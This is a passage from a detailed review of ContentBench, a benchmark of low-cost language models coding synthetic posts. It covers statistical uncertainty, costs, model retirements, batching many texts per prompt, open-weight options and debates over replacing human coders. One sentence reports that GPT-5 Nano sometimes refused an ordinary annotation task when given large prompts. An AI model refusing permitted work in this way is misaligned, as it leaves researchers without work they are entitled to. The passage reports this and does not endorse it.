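Even so, the selection seems to have made the posts only a little harder for the 59 models as a group. Their mean recall was about 51% on the hard-sarcasm split, against 52% for the sarcastic posts in the core split. The medians differ more, at 46% and 53%. If GPT-3.5 Turbo missed most sarcasm anyway, as its core score suggests, removing the posts it got right would have changed little. The hard-sarcasm posts would then be fairly typical of the sarcasm that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for this benchmark. The selection could still have lowered or raised individual models' scores, but only each model's recall on core sarcasm would show which.

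### How much the top places mean

Miller suggests treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set, so that a model's score on the sample estimates its score on the whole set. For ContentBench, the sample is the 1,000 posts, and the larger set would be all the posts that the same writing prompt, jury and selection rules could produce.

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If Haman built many such sets of 1,000 posts and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the model's score on the larger set. The standard formula starts from the standard error, where p is the observed score and n the number of posts:

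standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For p = 0.998 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 99.5% to just over 100%, although a score can't exceed 100%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains why this happens. The formula relies on an approximation that is poor near 0% and 100%, where the interval becomes too narrow and overstates how certain the score is. The paper focuses on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but the same problem affects a larger test with only two errors. It recommends, among other remedies, the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. For 998 matches in 1,000, that interval runs from about 99.3% to 99.9%.

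GPT-5 Mini's score of 99.0% has a Wilson interval of about 98.2% to 99.5%, which overlaps with the top model's. This overlap does not settle whether the two models differ, because both labelled the same posts. Miller recommends comparing models post by post, which removes the noise from some posts being harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also favours paired comparisons, because one error bar per model is generally not enough for every comparison on a leaderboard.

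Haman's tables do not list which posts each model missed, but the totals limit the possibilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, the leader, made two errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Preview, in third place, made six. The case most favourable to the leader is that its two errors were on posts that the Lite model also missed. The Lite model would then have missed four posts that the leader got right. If the two models were equally good, each of those four posts would be equally likely to have been missed by either model. The chance of the same model missing all four would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, well above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

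So the first three places could easily be in a different order on a new set of posts. The fourth-place model made eight errors, and whether it differs significantly from the leader is borderline, depending on whether those eight include the leader's two. GPT-5 Mini made ten errors, which is significantly more than the leader at the 5% level whichever posts it got wrong. But that level applies to a single comparison, and a list of 59 models allows a great many.

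The true uncertainty may well be greater, because the calculation treats the posts as independent, yet the three published examples of sarcasm follow nearly the same formula. If many posts resemble one another, 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test about three times as large.

Bowyer and colleagues also advise analysing the parts of a test separately. The top model's 498 matches on the core split give a Wilson interval of about 98.6% to 99.9%. In a single category of 100 posts, even a perfect score is compatible with a true recall as low as about 96%.

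The leaderboard lists GPT-4o-mini twice, at 55.0% with the date 18 July 2024 and at 54.5% without a date. If both names led to the same version, a model's score can change by roughly half a point between runs. By comparison, only 0.4 points separate the first- and third-placed models.

None of these intervals allows for mistakes in the jury's labels or for the difference between synthetic and real posts.

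### No published scores for newer models

Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on ResearchTalk. Haman plans to update the leaderboard as models and prices change, but in May 2026 the ContentBench website, *Testing LLMs for Content Analysis*, still listed September 2025 as the testing period. By December 2026 the scores were more than a year old.

We could learn little about the strongest models from new runs in any case. The leader already matches the jury on all but two posts, so a better model could gain at most 0.2 points, and a model that classified those two posts more accurately than the jury would get no credit for them. Small models that researchers can run on their own computers have far more room to improve, and Haman names closing that gap as a priority for future work.

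## What coding 50,000 posts costs and whether the models remain available

Coding 50,000 posts with the model that topped ContentBench would have cost about $5 in September 2025. The model is no longer available because Google shut it down on 17 February 2026, six days before Haman posted the paper.

### How the $5 figure comes about

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output), and output usually costs several times as much. For ContentBench, Haman counted about 295 input tokens and 5 output tokens per post. With prices in dollars per million tokens, the cost is:

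cost = posts × (295 × input price + 5 × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Google listed Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and Haman's table gives the same cost for the preview and regular versions. Coding 50,000 posts takes 14.75 million input tokens, which cost $4.425, and 250,000 output tokens, which cost $0.625, for a total of $5.05. Haman reports $5.10, based on the tokens Google billed rather than on rounded averages.

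Haman also suggests estimating the cost of coding 50,000 posts by multiplying the input price by 15. This shortcut gives $4.50 here, which is slightly low because it leaves out the output, about an eighth of the bill. It fails if the model has to write more than a label, because a 100-token explanation of each label would add $12.50.

Most of the input is instructions. An 80-word post is about 107 tokens, so the other 188 or so are instructions. Haman put the sentence about the expert research assistant in both the system prompt and the main prompt, so it is sent twice. A longer codebook would raise the cost of the same job, to about $80 with the 3,910-word codebook for party manifestos that Halterman and Keith collected.

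### The price ceiling and the batch tier

Gemini 2.5 Flash costs $0.30 per million input tokens at the standard rate, twice ContentBench's ceiling of $0.15. It qualifies because the ceiling applies to the lowest published price. Google and OpenAI both offer a batch discount to customers who submit many requests together and wait for the results. Google's discount is 50%, which brings Gemini 2.5 Flash to exactly $0.15.

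Haman did not use the batch discount, and the cost table shows standard prices. The top model therefore qualified for the benchmark on its batch price but is listed at its standard price. Coding 50,000 posts with it would have cost about $2.52 at the batch price, compared with slightly more than $5 at the standard price.

Other models cost less than the leader. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Preview matched the jury on 99.4% of posts at $1.59 per 50,000, and Gemini 2.0 Flash matched it on 99.2% at $1.57. The ContentBench website's claim of "tens of thousands of posts per dollar" is true of these two models but not of the leader, which codes about 9,800 posts per dollar.

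A few of the lowest figures are unreliable for budgeting. Llama 3.3 70B is listed at $0.19 and the similar Llama 3.1 70B at $1.54, and providers on OpenRouter sometimes run temporary discounts, according to the website. The Gemma models are listed at $0.00 because Haman used Google's free access. Under the terms for that access, Google can use customers' content to improve its products, so the free access would be a bad choice for confidential interviews or private messages.

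### What people would cost

At one minute per post, one person would need about 833 hours to code 50,000 posts, so every $10 of hourly pay adds roughly $8,300 to the cost. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, one coder would cost about $16,700 and two coders working independently about $33,300. The model's $5.10 would pay one coder for about 15 posts.

Crowd workers are cheaper. At the rates in the study by Gilardi and colleagues, labeling each of 50,000 posts once would cost a little under $5,000.

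The $5 covers only the labelling. Somebody still has to write the codebook, as they would for a project with human coders. Testing ten versions of a prompt on 500 posts each would cost about 50 cents in model fees, but a researcher has to read the results and work out what went wrong.

The largest extra cost is usually the human-labelled sample, the subset of a project's own texts that people code to check the model. If two people each code 500 posts at one minute per post, they need almost 17 hours in total, which costs about $330 at the same assumed wage. That is 65 times the cost of running the model but only about 1% of the cost of having two people code everything, so using a model still saves most of the cost of coding a large collection.

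Much of the saving from using a model disappears on a small collection. Two people could code 1,000 posts in 33 hours, and coding a sample of 500 to check the model would take half that time.

These sums also weaken the case for considering only cheap models. Haman argues that a much more expensive model may be impractical for 50,000 posts. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 as its most capable reasoning model. It costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements. Labelling 50,000 ContentBench posts would cost $64, or about $264 if the model also wrote 200 tokens of reasoning for each post. Both figures are below the cost of the human-labelled sample. The model's price matters much more at 5 million posts, where Gemini 4 Carbon would cost $6,400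 without the reasoning and $26,400 with it, against about $505 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Putting many texts in one prompt

Researchers usually send one text at a time and repeat the instructions with each. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested whether they could send many texts together without losing accuracy. (This has nothing to do with the batch tier, which changes the price of a request and not its contents.)

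Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba coded 3,962 tweets about content moderation from the study by Gilardi and colleagues. Two trained research assistants had already coded the tweets, and their disagreements were resolved in the final labels. The models judged whether a tweet was relevant, whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution, what its topic was, and where it stood on Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Each model did each task with between 1 and 1,000 tweets per prompt.

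Six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy at up to 100 tweets per prompt, while the cost fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost the least accuracy, never more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000 tweets per prompt. The Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points at that size.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano lost 27 to 36 points when given 250 or more tweets per prompt, and the software could not read many of their answers. GPT-5 Nano's performance began to decline at only five tweets per prompt, and in early runs with large prompts it sometimes refused the task. GPT-5 Mini came fifth on ContentBench with 99.0% agreement, so a model that codes single posts very well may still fail when it receives hundreds at once.

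Of the tasks, judging relevance suffered most, with losses of 5 to 9 points for most models at 1,000 tweets. Accuracy on topic rose for several models, and Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing many tweets together helped the models draw boundaries between topics.

A second experiment kept 25 tweets per prompt and asked more questions about each one. With ten questions, every model except GPT-5 Nano stayed within 2.2 points of its single-question accuracy. With 25 questions, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points and GPT-5 Nano lost 15.5. To test whether the longer prompt caused the loss, Pipal and colleagues added background text to a four-question prompt until it was as long as the 25-question prompt. Accuracy stayed at the four-question level, so the loss came from the number of questions.

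By one estimate, coding 100,000 tweets on four questions with a mid-priced model would cost about $337 if each prompt contained one tweet and one question, and less than $50 if each contained 25 tweets and all four questions.

This is good evidence that 25 or even 100 short texts per prompt is safe for many models, but much weaker evidence about the largest batches. Each condition ran only once, with the tweets in one fixed order. At 1,000 per prompt, all 783 tweets in the stance task fit into one request, so one bad response could have ruined the score. Pipal and colleagues also did not check the answers about sarcasm, which was one of the extra questions they added to lengthen the list.

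Putting several posts in one prompt saves more when the instructions are long. ContentBench's instructions are short, so sending 25 posts per prompt would cut the leading model's bill only from $5.05 to about $2.34, which is hardly worth the risk of missing some sarcasm. With the longer party manifesto codebook, the bill would fall from about $80 to just over $5.

### Google has withdrawn all six of its top-ten models

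Six of the ten highest-ranked models on ContentBench came from Google. Google (2026) records most of their launches and shutdowns in the release notes for the Gemini API, the service Haman used to run them. The notice about Gemini 2.5 Flash in the table below comes from Releasebot.

| Rank | Model | Agreement with jury | Withdrawn | Replacement named by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 99.8% | 17 February 2026 | None |
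| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 1 December 2026 | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Preview | 99.4% | 31 March 2026 | 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview |
| 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 1 June 2026 | 3.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| 9 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 98.0% | 1 June 2026 | 3.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| 10 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.2% | 29 September 2025 | None |

Google launched the two preview models on 25 September 2025 and shut down Gemini 1.5 Flash four days later, so all six models were available together for less than a week. The top-ranked model was available for less than five months.

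Google had announced the February shutdown in its release notes on 15 January, but some customers missed it. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Issue with gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025*, a user who had relied on the model for a couple of months reported that requests had suddenly started failing and that the model's page had no warning.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second, remained available the longest. Earlier in 2026 it failed without notice, months before the shutdown date Google had given, but the service soon came back. One of the people who complained, in *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, was a student whose bachelor's thesis depended on the model. Since 1 December, Google has sent every request for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

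The older model may remain available on Google's separate cloud platform for businesses. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, written by a customer of that platform, describes a notice that the model would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October 2026.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ranked fifteenth with 96.1%, is the highest-ranked Google model that still runs on the Gemini API. Since 18 September, Google has limited it to customers who had used it before, so a new project can't adopt it.

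### Whether the replacements are cheap enough

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs the same as the model it replaces. Vercel, which resells access without a markup, lists it at $0.30 for input and $2.50 for output, and OpenRouter's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite (batch)* lists a batch input price of $0.15. Its price is therefore exactly at ContentBench's ceiling. Coding 50,000 posts would again cost about $5.05 if the token counts stayed the same.

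Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also qualifies, with a batch input price of $0.125 on Google's price list of May 2026. But its standard price is $0.25 for input and $1.50 for output, or about $4.06 per 50,000 posts. The Flash Lite preview it replaced cost $1.59, so a team that chose the preview in 2025 now pays about two and a half times as much for its replacement.

The larger replacements are too expensive to qualify. Some users who lost the top-ranked model planned to move to Gemini 3 Flash, which costs $0.25 for input even in the batch tier. Google recommends both Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite for new projects. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists 3.8 Flash at $0.75 for input until the end of 2026 and $1.50 after that. Even half of either price is well above the ceiling.

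None of these replacements was among the 59 models tested, so how well they agree with the jury is unknown. Testing Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on all 1,000 posts would cost about 10 cents.

### Why a vanished model prevents exact replication

Replicating a study means repeating its procedure to see whether the result holds, and when a model does the coding, the model is part of that procedure. Other researchers can still download ContentBench's posts, read the prompt and recalculate the scores, but they can no longer run the top-ranked model. If its successor reached only 97%, they could not tell whether the two models differ or whether something was wrong with the original run.

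A redirect can do more damage than a shutdown because the researcher may not notice it. A request to a model that has been shut down returns an error, but a program that requests Gemini 2.5 Flash may keep running and collect labels from a different model. The settings may change too. Haman set the temperature to 0, but Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* states that the new model ignores custom temperatures and uses its default of 1.

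Suppose a team used Gemini 2.5 Flash in November 2026 to code posts from 2025. In December, the team ran the same program on posts from 2026, but the program now used a new model. If the new model labeled more of the 2026 posts sarcastic, people might have become more sarcastic, or the new model might be more likely to label a post sarcastic. If the team noticed the change of model, it could separate these two explanations by having the new model code the 2025 posts again.

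Switching to the replacement a provider recommends doesn't solve the problem of model retirements for long. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini 弃用* (2025), the Chinese version of its model retirement schedule, recommended Gemini 2.5 Flash to users of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A team that followed this advice would have been using its third model within a year.

Haman acknowledges that any test of a commercial model shows only how it performed at the time, and says that one of the project's two main goals involves open-weight models that run locally.

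### What open-weight models offer

A researcher can download an open-weight model and run the same model ten years later, because no company can withdraw the saved copy. The texts can also stay on the researcher's computer, which matters when they are confidential.

The obstacle is memory. Models are commonly stored with 2 bytes per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 54 gigabytes. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, reduces that to 13.5 gigabytes. The table shows the same calculation for five open-weight models from Haman's list. Running a model takes some additional memory.

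| Model | Overall agreement | Hard-sarcasm recall | Memory at 2 bytes | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3% | 4.2% | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 80.5% | 70.0% | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.6% | 53.4% | 24 GB | 6 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.1% | 96.6% | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.7% | 91.6% | 140 GB | 35 GB |

Gemma 3 27B recognised nearly all the hard sarcasm, so Haman's conclusion that local models can't yet handle irony is too broad. It holds for the smallest models, such as the one Haman cites, Llama 3.2 3B, which doesn't need a dedicated graphics processor. In compressed form, Gemma 3 27B should fit on a single high-end consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which many university departments could afford. Uncompressed, it needs a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes or several smaller cards. Even at two seconds per post,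 a local machine would finish 50,000 posts in 28 hours.

Compressing a model can change some of its answers, and Haman tested Gemma through Google's service, not on a local machine. A team that compresses Gemma should rerun the 1,000 posts before relying on the 97.1% result.

Open weights also help only if researchers record the exact file they used. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 80.5%, the best of the small models in the table, but Haman lists it without a version number, and the two numbered versions scored much lower. Anyone trying to reproduce the 80.5% would first have to work out which version produced it.

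## Three views on replacing human coders

Labeling 50,000 posts with a language model now costs a few dollars, so price rarely decides whether a project should use one. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the labels. Some think capable models can do most coding. Others accept model coding only if people also label a sample of each project's own texts. A third group wants people to keep doing some kinds of interpretation, however well the models score. The groups overlap, and a few of the strongest advocates of model coding also insist on human checks.

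### Models can do most coding

Coding is mostly applying written rules to texts. People often apply those rules inconsistently, so if models are at least as consistent, there is no reason to presume that a human label is more accurate than a model's. Models can also code collections too large for any team to read. Researchers should therefore leave most coding to models and spend their time deciding what to measure.

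Törnberg (2023) made an early version of this argument in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*. Törnberg writes that human coders are slow, costly and biased, and have limited attention. These limits have kept interpretive research small in scale and exposed it to complaints that it lacks rigour and is hard to replicate. They also hide language patterns that appear only across thousands or millions of words.

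Törnberg asked GPT-4 to guess whether the US senators who wrote 500 tweets were Democrats or Republicans. The model did better than two political scientists and every individual crowd worker. One tweet praised "a friend, a neighbor, a mom" who might soon join the country's highest court. GPT-4 answered "Republican" and explained that the tweet probably referred to Amy Coney Barrett, whom President Trump had nominated to the Supreme Court. Seven of the ten crowd workers also got it right. Törnberg's point is that GPT-4 can make inferences about context and intention that people had thought only humans could make.

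A senator's party is on record, so Törnberg could score both the human coders and the model against the correct answer. Few categories in content analysis allow this; there is no record, for example, of which posts are sarcastic. The two political scientists didn't specialise in American politics, so specialists might have done better.

Törnberg published a journal article on the same task in 2025. Haman cites it together with work by Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024), who found GPT-4 highly accurate on political texts from several countries and languages. Models trained on GPT-4's labels also performed about as well as models trained on human labels.

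*LLMs outperforming humans in complex text analysis is good news for researchers* supports the claim that people are inconsistent. Bermejo and three co-authors gave 146 people and four models the same questions about Spanish news articles, such as whether an article criticised the local government and who made the criticism. The models did better on long, complex articles than the people did on short, simple ones. Tiredness can't explain much of this, because each person read only three articles. But that also gave them little chance to learn the task the way assistants on a real project would.

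The most developed version of the argument doesn't depend on models being better than people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) start from the point that when a model and a person label a text differently, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both labels. Comparing the model's label with the human one can't show which is the case.

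Nakamura and colleagues therefore also compare people with one another. In their replication of 14 political science studies, recent models disagreed with people about as often as people disagreed with each other, and mostly on the same texts. They conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity and that there is "little empirical basis" for preferring attentive human coders on quality alone. They limit this claim to people and models working from the same written instructions and do not extend it to trained expert coders.

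Even so, the argument has a gap, because two coders can disagree with a third equally often and still make different kinds of mistakes. One may make random errors while the other always errs in the same direction, and only the second would bias a comparison between groups.

Nakamura and colleagues still want researchers to code a small random sample by hand, but to test the codebook more than the coder. They consider this step necessary whoever codes the rest. Several models then label more texts, and people review the ones on which the models disagree. If some texts remain ambiguous after the researchers have revised the codebook, the study reports a range. Suppose a project has 1,000 posts, of which 200 are clearly sarcastic and 50 could go either way. The lowest possible share of sarcasm counts none of the 50, and the highest counts all of them:

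lowest share = 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%

highest share = (200 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 25%

Haman is more cautious than the title of the ContentBench paper might suggest. Haman calls the evidence "preliminary but notable" and writes that no single study can settle the debate over replacement. Haman also says that agreement with the jury is not "definitive evidence of parity with trained human coding teams". Haman does think that with cheap coding, labour is no longer the main obstacle, and validation, reporting and governance matter more. The paper leaves open whether a published study may ever rely on model coding alone, and who should correct the record if a model's labels turn out to be biased after its provider has changed the model.

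### Every project needs its own human-labelled sample

Researchers who insist on a human-labelled sample generally agree that models are often good coders. They object that nobody can tell in advance which tasks a model will do badly, and that the model's errors may correlate with whatever the study measures. A good score on someone else's texts rules out neither problem, so people have to label some of the project's own texts.

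In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) describe the risk of skipping validation. A researcher who skips it loses little if the strong results in published tests carry over to the new task, but ends up with inaccurate labels if they don't. Without human labels, the researcher can't tell which has happened.

In their own tests, GPT-4 did well on many of the 27 tasks, but on nine of them it either missed more than half the texts in a category or filled the category mostly with texts that didn't belong. Even within one collection of political speeches, its F1 score was 0.81 on one task and 0.26 on another. A researcher who checked only the first task would have trusted GPT-4 far too much on the second. Current models probably fail less often than GPT-4, which is now old, but that weakens the argument only if researchers can also predict where the remaining failures will be.

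Public tests may also overstate the accuracy of models that saw the answers during training. Pangakis and Wolken avoided this by using datasets from password-protected archives or directly from other researchers. ContentBench's posts and labels are public, so later models may have trained on them.

The procedure they recommend has four steps:

1. The researchers write a codebook.
2. People and the model both code the same 250 texts.
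3. The researchers study the model's errors and revise the prompt.
4. They test the revised prompt on another 1,000 human-labelled texts.

The last step needs new texts because a prompt adjusted to fit 250 examples may work well only on those. At a minute per text, one person would need about 21 hours to label all 1,250. The model can still help with a task it can't do alone. On 20 of the 27 tasks, GPT-4's recall was higher than its precision, so Pangakis and Wolken suggest letting the model pick out candidates for a category and having people remove the ones that don't belong.

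Errors are a more serious problem when they follow a pattern. Suppose the sociologist who wants to know whether people mock psychology papers more than physics papers has 1,000 posts about each field, and that 100 posts in each set are sarcastic. A model catches 90 of the sarcastic posts about psychology but only 50 of those about physics, perhaps because the physics jokes are more technical, and makes no other mistakes. It has labelled 1,940 of the 2,000 posts correctly, or 97%, but the study would report 9% sarcasm in psychology and 5% in physics when the true rate is 10% in both.

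Such patterns do occur. Haman cites research by Ashwin and colleagues in which a model's errors in coding interviews were related to characteristics of the people interviewed. Puschmann and Meyer (2026), in *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, describe a study of social media content about the war between Russia and Ukraine in which models chose "neutral" more often than human coders did. A researcher who relied on the models' labels would have underestimated how partisan the debate was. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, found that researchers can also change a study's conclusions by picking a different model or rewording a prompt.

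Benchmarks can still help researchers choose a model, and Haman cites Lin and Zhang (2025), who call for benchmarks that reflect the theoretical and empirical priorities of social science.

Nakamura and colleagues object to treating human labels as the truth. Pangakis and Wolken do treat them that way, because the original studies used several coders or an expert and had passed peer review. Those labels will still contain mistakes, and Haman cites simulations in which imperfect human labels led to wrong conclusions about how well a classifier performed. A sensible remedy is to have two people code the sample independently. If they agree on only 85% of texts, a model that matches either of them 85% of the time may be doing as well as the codebook allows.

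Both sides have people code a random sample, so they are closer in practice than they sound. They differ mainly over what to do when the model's label doesn't match the human one. Pangakis and Wolken count a mismatch as the model's error and try to improve the prompt, while Nakamura and colleagues first ask whether the codebook is clear. Puschmann and Meyer lean towards the second approach for vague categories, where unstable labels may reveal a theoretical question the researchers haven't resolved.

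Törnberg belongs to both camps, since the 2023 paper that favours models so strongly also states that "validation remains crucial". One reason it gives is that models misinterpret badly written instructions, as people do, but unlike people they seldom indicate uncertainty.

### Some interpretation should stay with people

Many qualitative researchers reject the assumption, made in the coding discussed so far, that disagreements between coders should be resolved. They argue that a text's meaning depends on its context and its reader, so two careful readers may disagree without either being wrong, and their disagreement may be worth reporting. They also value coding as a way to get to know their material. If they are right, a model that reproduces the majority's label serves only part of the research's purpose.

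Two researchers might read an interview in which a factory worker says of the managers, "They did what they could." One researcher, a former manager, hears sympathy, while the other, who grew up in a family of factory workers, hears resignation. A content analyst would add a rule to the codebook so that both coders chose the same label. An interpretive researcher might write a chapter about the ambiguity and how each reader's background shaped what they heard.

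Some qualitative researchers doubt that agreement between coders is necessary, or even appropriate, in their work, and Haman cites O'Connor and Joffe (2020) on this dispute. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke go further. In their approach, reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher develops themes through repeated reading and examines how their own position affects the result. Glessmer (2026), an academic who blogs about teaching and research, quotes them as rejecting the idea that coding can ever be accurate, because it is inherently interpretive. A score for agreement with a jury would mean nothing in this kind of research, whether it was 99.8% or 50%.

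### An open letter and its critics

In December 2025, the journal *Qualitative Inquiry* published *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*, an open letter with 419 signatories from 32 countries. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue that reflexive analysis requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". They consider using a model inconsistent with the method because a model has no position in the world to reflect on. Their objection is to what a model is, so it would also apply to a more capable one.

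The letter also makes an ethical argument, which Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, summarises as harm to the environment and to the workers who filter toxic content for AI companies. The signatories treat this as connected to their argument about method, but it can be considered separately, and it would apply just as much to a model that sorts posts into five categories.

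Tanisha Jowsey, the letter's lead author, and other colleagues had also asked Microsoft's Copilot to carry out a thematic analysis of five open datasets, and compared its output with the published findings. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, discusses one of these comparisons, which used interviews and focus groups with 12 parents and 21 practitioners. The original researchers found ten themes covering both groups. Copilot produced eight, all about the parents. It also invented seven of the eight quotations it supplied and altered the other.

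De Paoli blames the design of the test for Copilot's poor results. Jowsey and colleagues gave Copilot the whole dataset at once, asked for all six phases of thematic analysis in a single complicated prompt, and made little attempt to improve the result. Researchers who use these models usually feed in a small amount of material at a time, run each phase separately and revise the prompt as they go. The test also dates from September 2024, so it is poor evidence about what models can do now. It does show what could go wrong if a student pastes a set of interviews into a chatbot and trusts the answer.

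De Paoli's larger complaint is that the letter rests on philosophical assumptions about thinking. Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether people could tell a machine's answers from a human's. De Paoli wants qualitative researchers to make a similar change and ask whether a person working with a model can produce an analysis comparable to a human analyst's. This is a good question for research that aims to describe what participants said, but it doesn't answer the letter. The signatories value an analysis partly because it is a particular person's considered reading, so a text that only resembled one would not be enough for them.

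De Paoli also responds to critics who distrust models because nobody can see how they reach their answers, pointing out that people board aeroplanes without understanding them. But passengers trust aeroplanes because engineers and regulators have tested them thoroughly, so the comparison is an argument for validating models.

Other critics of the letter defend more modest uses. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that a model, much like existing software for organising qualitative data, can support reflexive analysis if the researcher stays in control. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* proposes using models to find alternative readings and cases that contradict an interpretation, while people still make the judgement.

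*Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) gives an example from a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions. A model classified a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The researchers had dismissed the anecdote, and the disagreement made them reconsider what they counted as reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells AI software for qualitative research, and so has a commercial interest in the example. Goh also cites the model's 96% agreement with experts, but readers who commented on the article rejected agreement as a measure of quality in reflexive work. The anecdote is better evidence than the agreement figure because it shows researchers reflecting on their own criteria in response to the model's output.

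The letter therefore makes a strong case against handing a whole reflexive analysis to a model, but a much weaker one against asking a model for passages that might contradict a theme. The second use still carries some risk, because a researcher who has seen the model's reading may find it hard to return to their own first reading. In the experiment on subjective material that Haman cites, people's labels changed after they saw a model's suggestions.

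### Why the argument is weaker for fixed categories

ContentBench's task is very different from reflexive analysis. The researcher defines the five categories in advance and wants every competent coder to use them the same way. If one coder's background leads them to call more posts sarcastic, the researcher will usually treat that as a reliability problem. The signatories of the letter make a similar distinction, describing content analysis as a word-counting technique that software can take over.

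Content analysis involves more than that description suggests. Counting words would not reveal the sarcasm about participant 12, since nearly all the words were complimentary. Some fixed categories also depend heavily on who is reading. Haman cites evidence that coders' demographic backgrounds systematically affect their judgements, and a proposal to include coders with varied life experience for that reason. In a study of whether posts are offensive, for example, younger and older coders might disagree consistently. A single label from a model would hide this disagreement, which could be the study's most interesting result.

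The case for human coders therefore depends more on the research question than on whether the categories are fixed. It is weak for counting posts that contain sarcastic criticism, but strong for studying how different readers understand those posts.

### What researchers learn by coding

Coding also trains the people who do it. A research assistant who reads thousands of posts learns which categories overlap and which cases the codebook doesn't cover. Haman asks what will happen to graduate training if models take over this work, and which skills researchers will need. The answers are still unclear, and the usual claims on both sides are based more on experience than on measurement.

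A project with a human-labelled sample would keep some of the most instructive work. Students would still draft the codebook, code a few hundred texts and argue about the difficult ones. They would mainly lose the repetitive coding, and few people learn much from that after thousands of posts.

Students who read only a sample would also see fewer rare cases. A kind of post that appears once in every 1,000 would turn up about 50 times in a collection of 50,000, but about 60% of random samples of 500 would contain none, so a student might never discover that the codebook needed another category. Someone also has to judge whether a model's labels are good, and that skill probably comes from having coded. This concern applies to ContentBench's categories as much as to open-ended interpretation, but it is a reason to keep some coding for students, not to have people code everything.

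### Three questions of fact

No experiment can settle whether a reflexive analysis needs a human author, because the answer depends on what the analysis is for. When the categories are fixed, most of the disagreement is about what counts as correct, whether results transfer to other texts, and whether small errors matter.

Pangakis and Wolken judge correctness by human labels, Haman by the jury's labels, and Nakamura and colleagues think some texts have no single correct label.

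ContentBench's posts are short, synthetic and mostly clear-cut, so it matters whether high scores on them predict high scores on real texts with other categories. The more reliably they do, the less checking each new project needs.

A model that mislabels 3% of posts may leave a study's conclusion intact, or it may produce a false difference between psychology and physics. The outcome depends on where the errors fall and how small a difference the researcher is trying to detect.

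## Whether agreement among three models is a sound standard

Haman defends the jury's labels partly by pointing out that human labels contain mistakes too. He cites simulations by Song and colleagues (2020), which found a substantial risk of wrong conclusions when researchers check a classifier against imperfect human labels. Haman relies on unanimity to remove doubtful posts and to stop any one model from settling a label, so that when a tested model disagrees with the jury, the mistake is probably the tested model's. He claims only that the labels are a stable "high-consensus reference", not that they are objectively true.

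The warning about imperfect labels applies whether people or models produced them. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a coder who is always right scores 90%, while a coder who matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%. The defence of the standard therefore depends on how often all three models agree on a wrong label.

### How much protection unanimity gives

Suppose each juror mislabels 5% of posts, their mistakes are unrelated, and each mistake is equally likely to fall on any of the four wrong labels. The chance that all three choose the same wrong label is:

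4 × (0.05 ÷ 4)³ ≈ 0.000008

That is about 8 posts in a million. But if the jurors always make the same mistakes, they agree on a wrong label for 5 posts in 100, and requiring unanimity does not reduce errors. In a benchmark of 1,000 posts, the first case would almost certainly produce no wrong labels and the second about 50.

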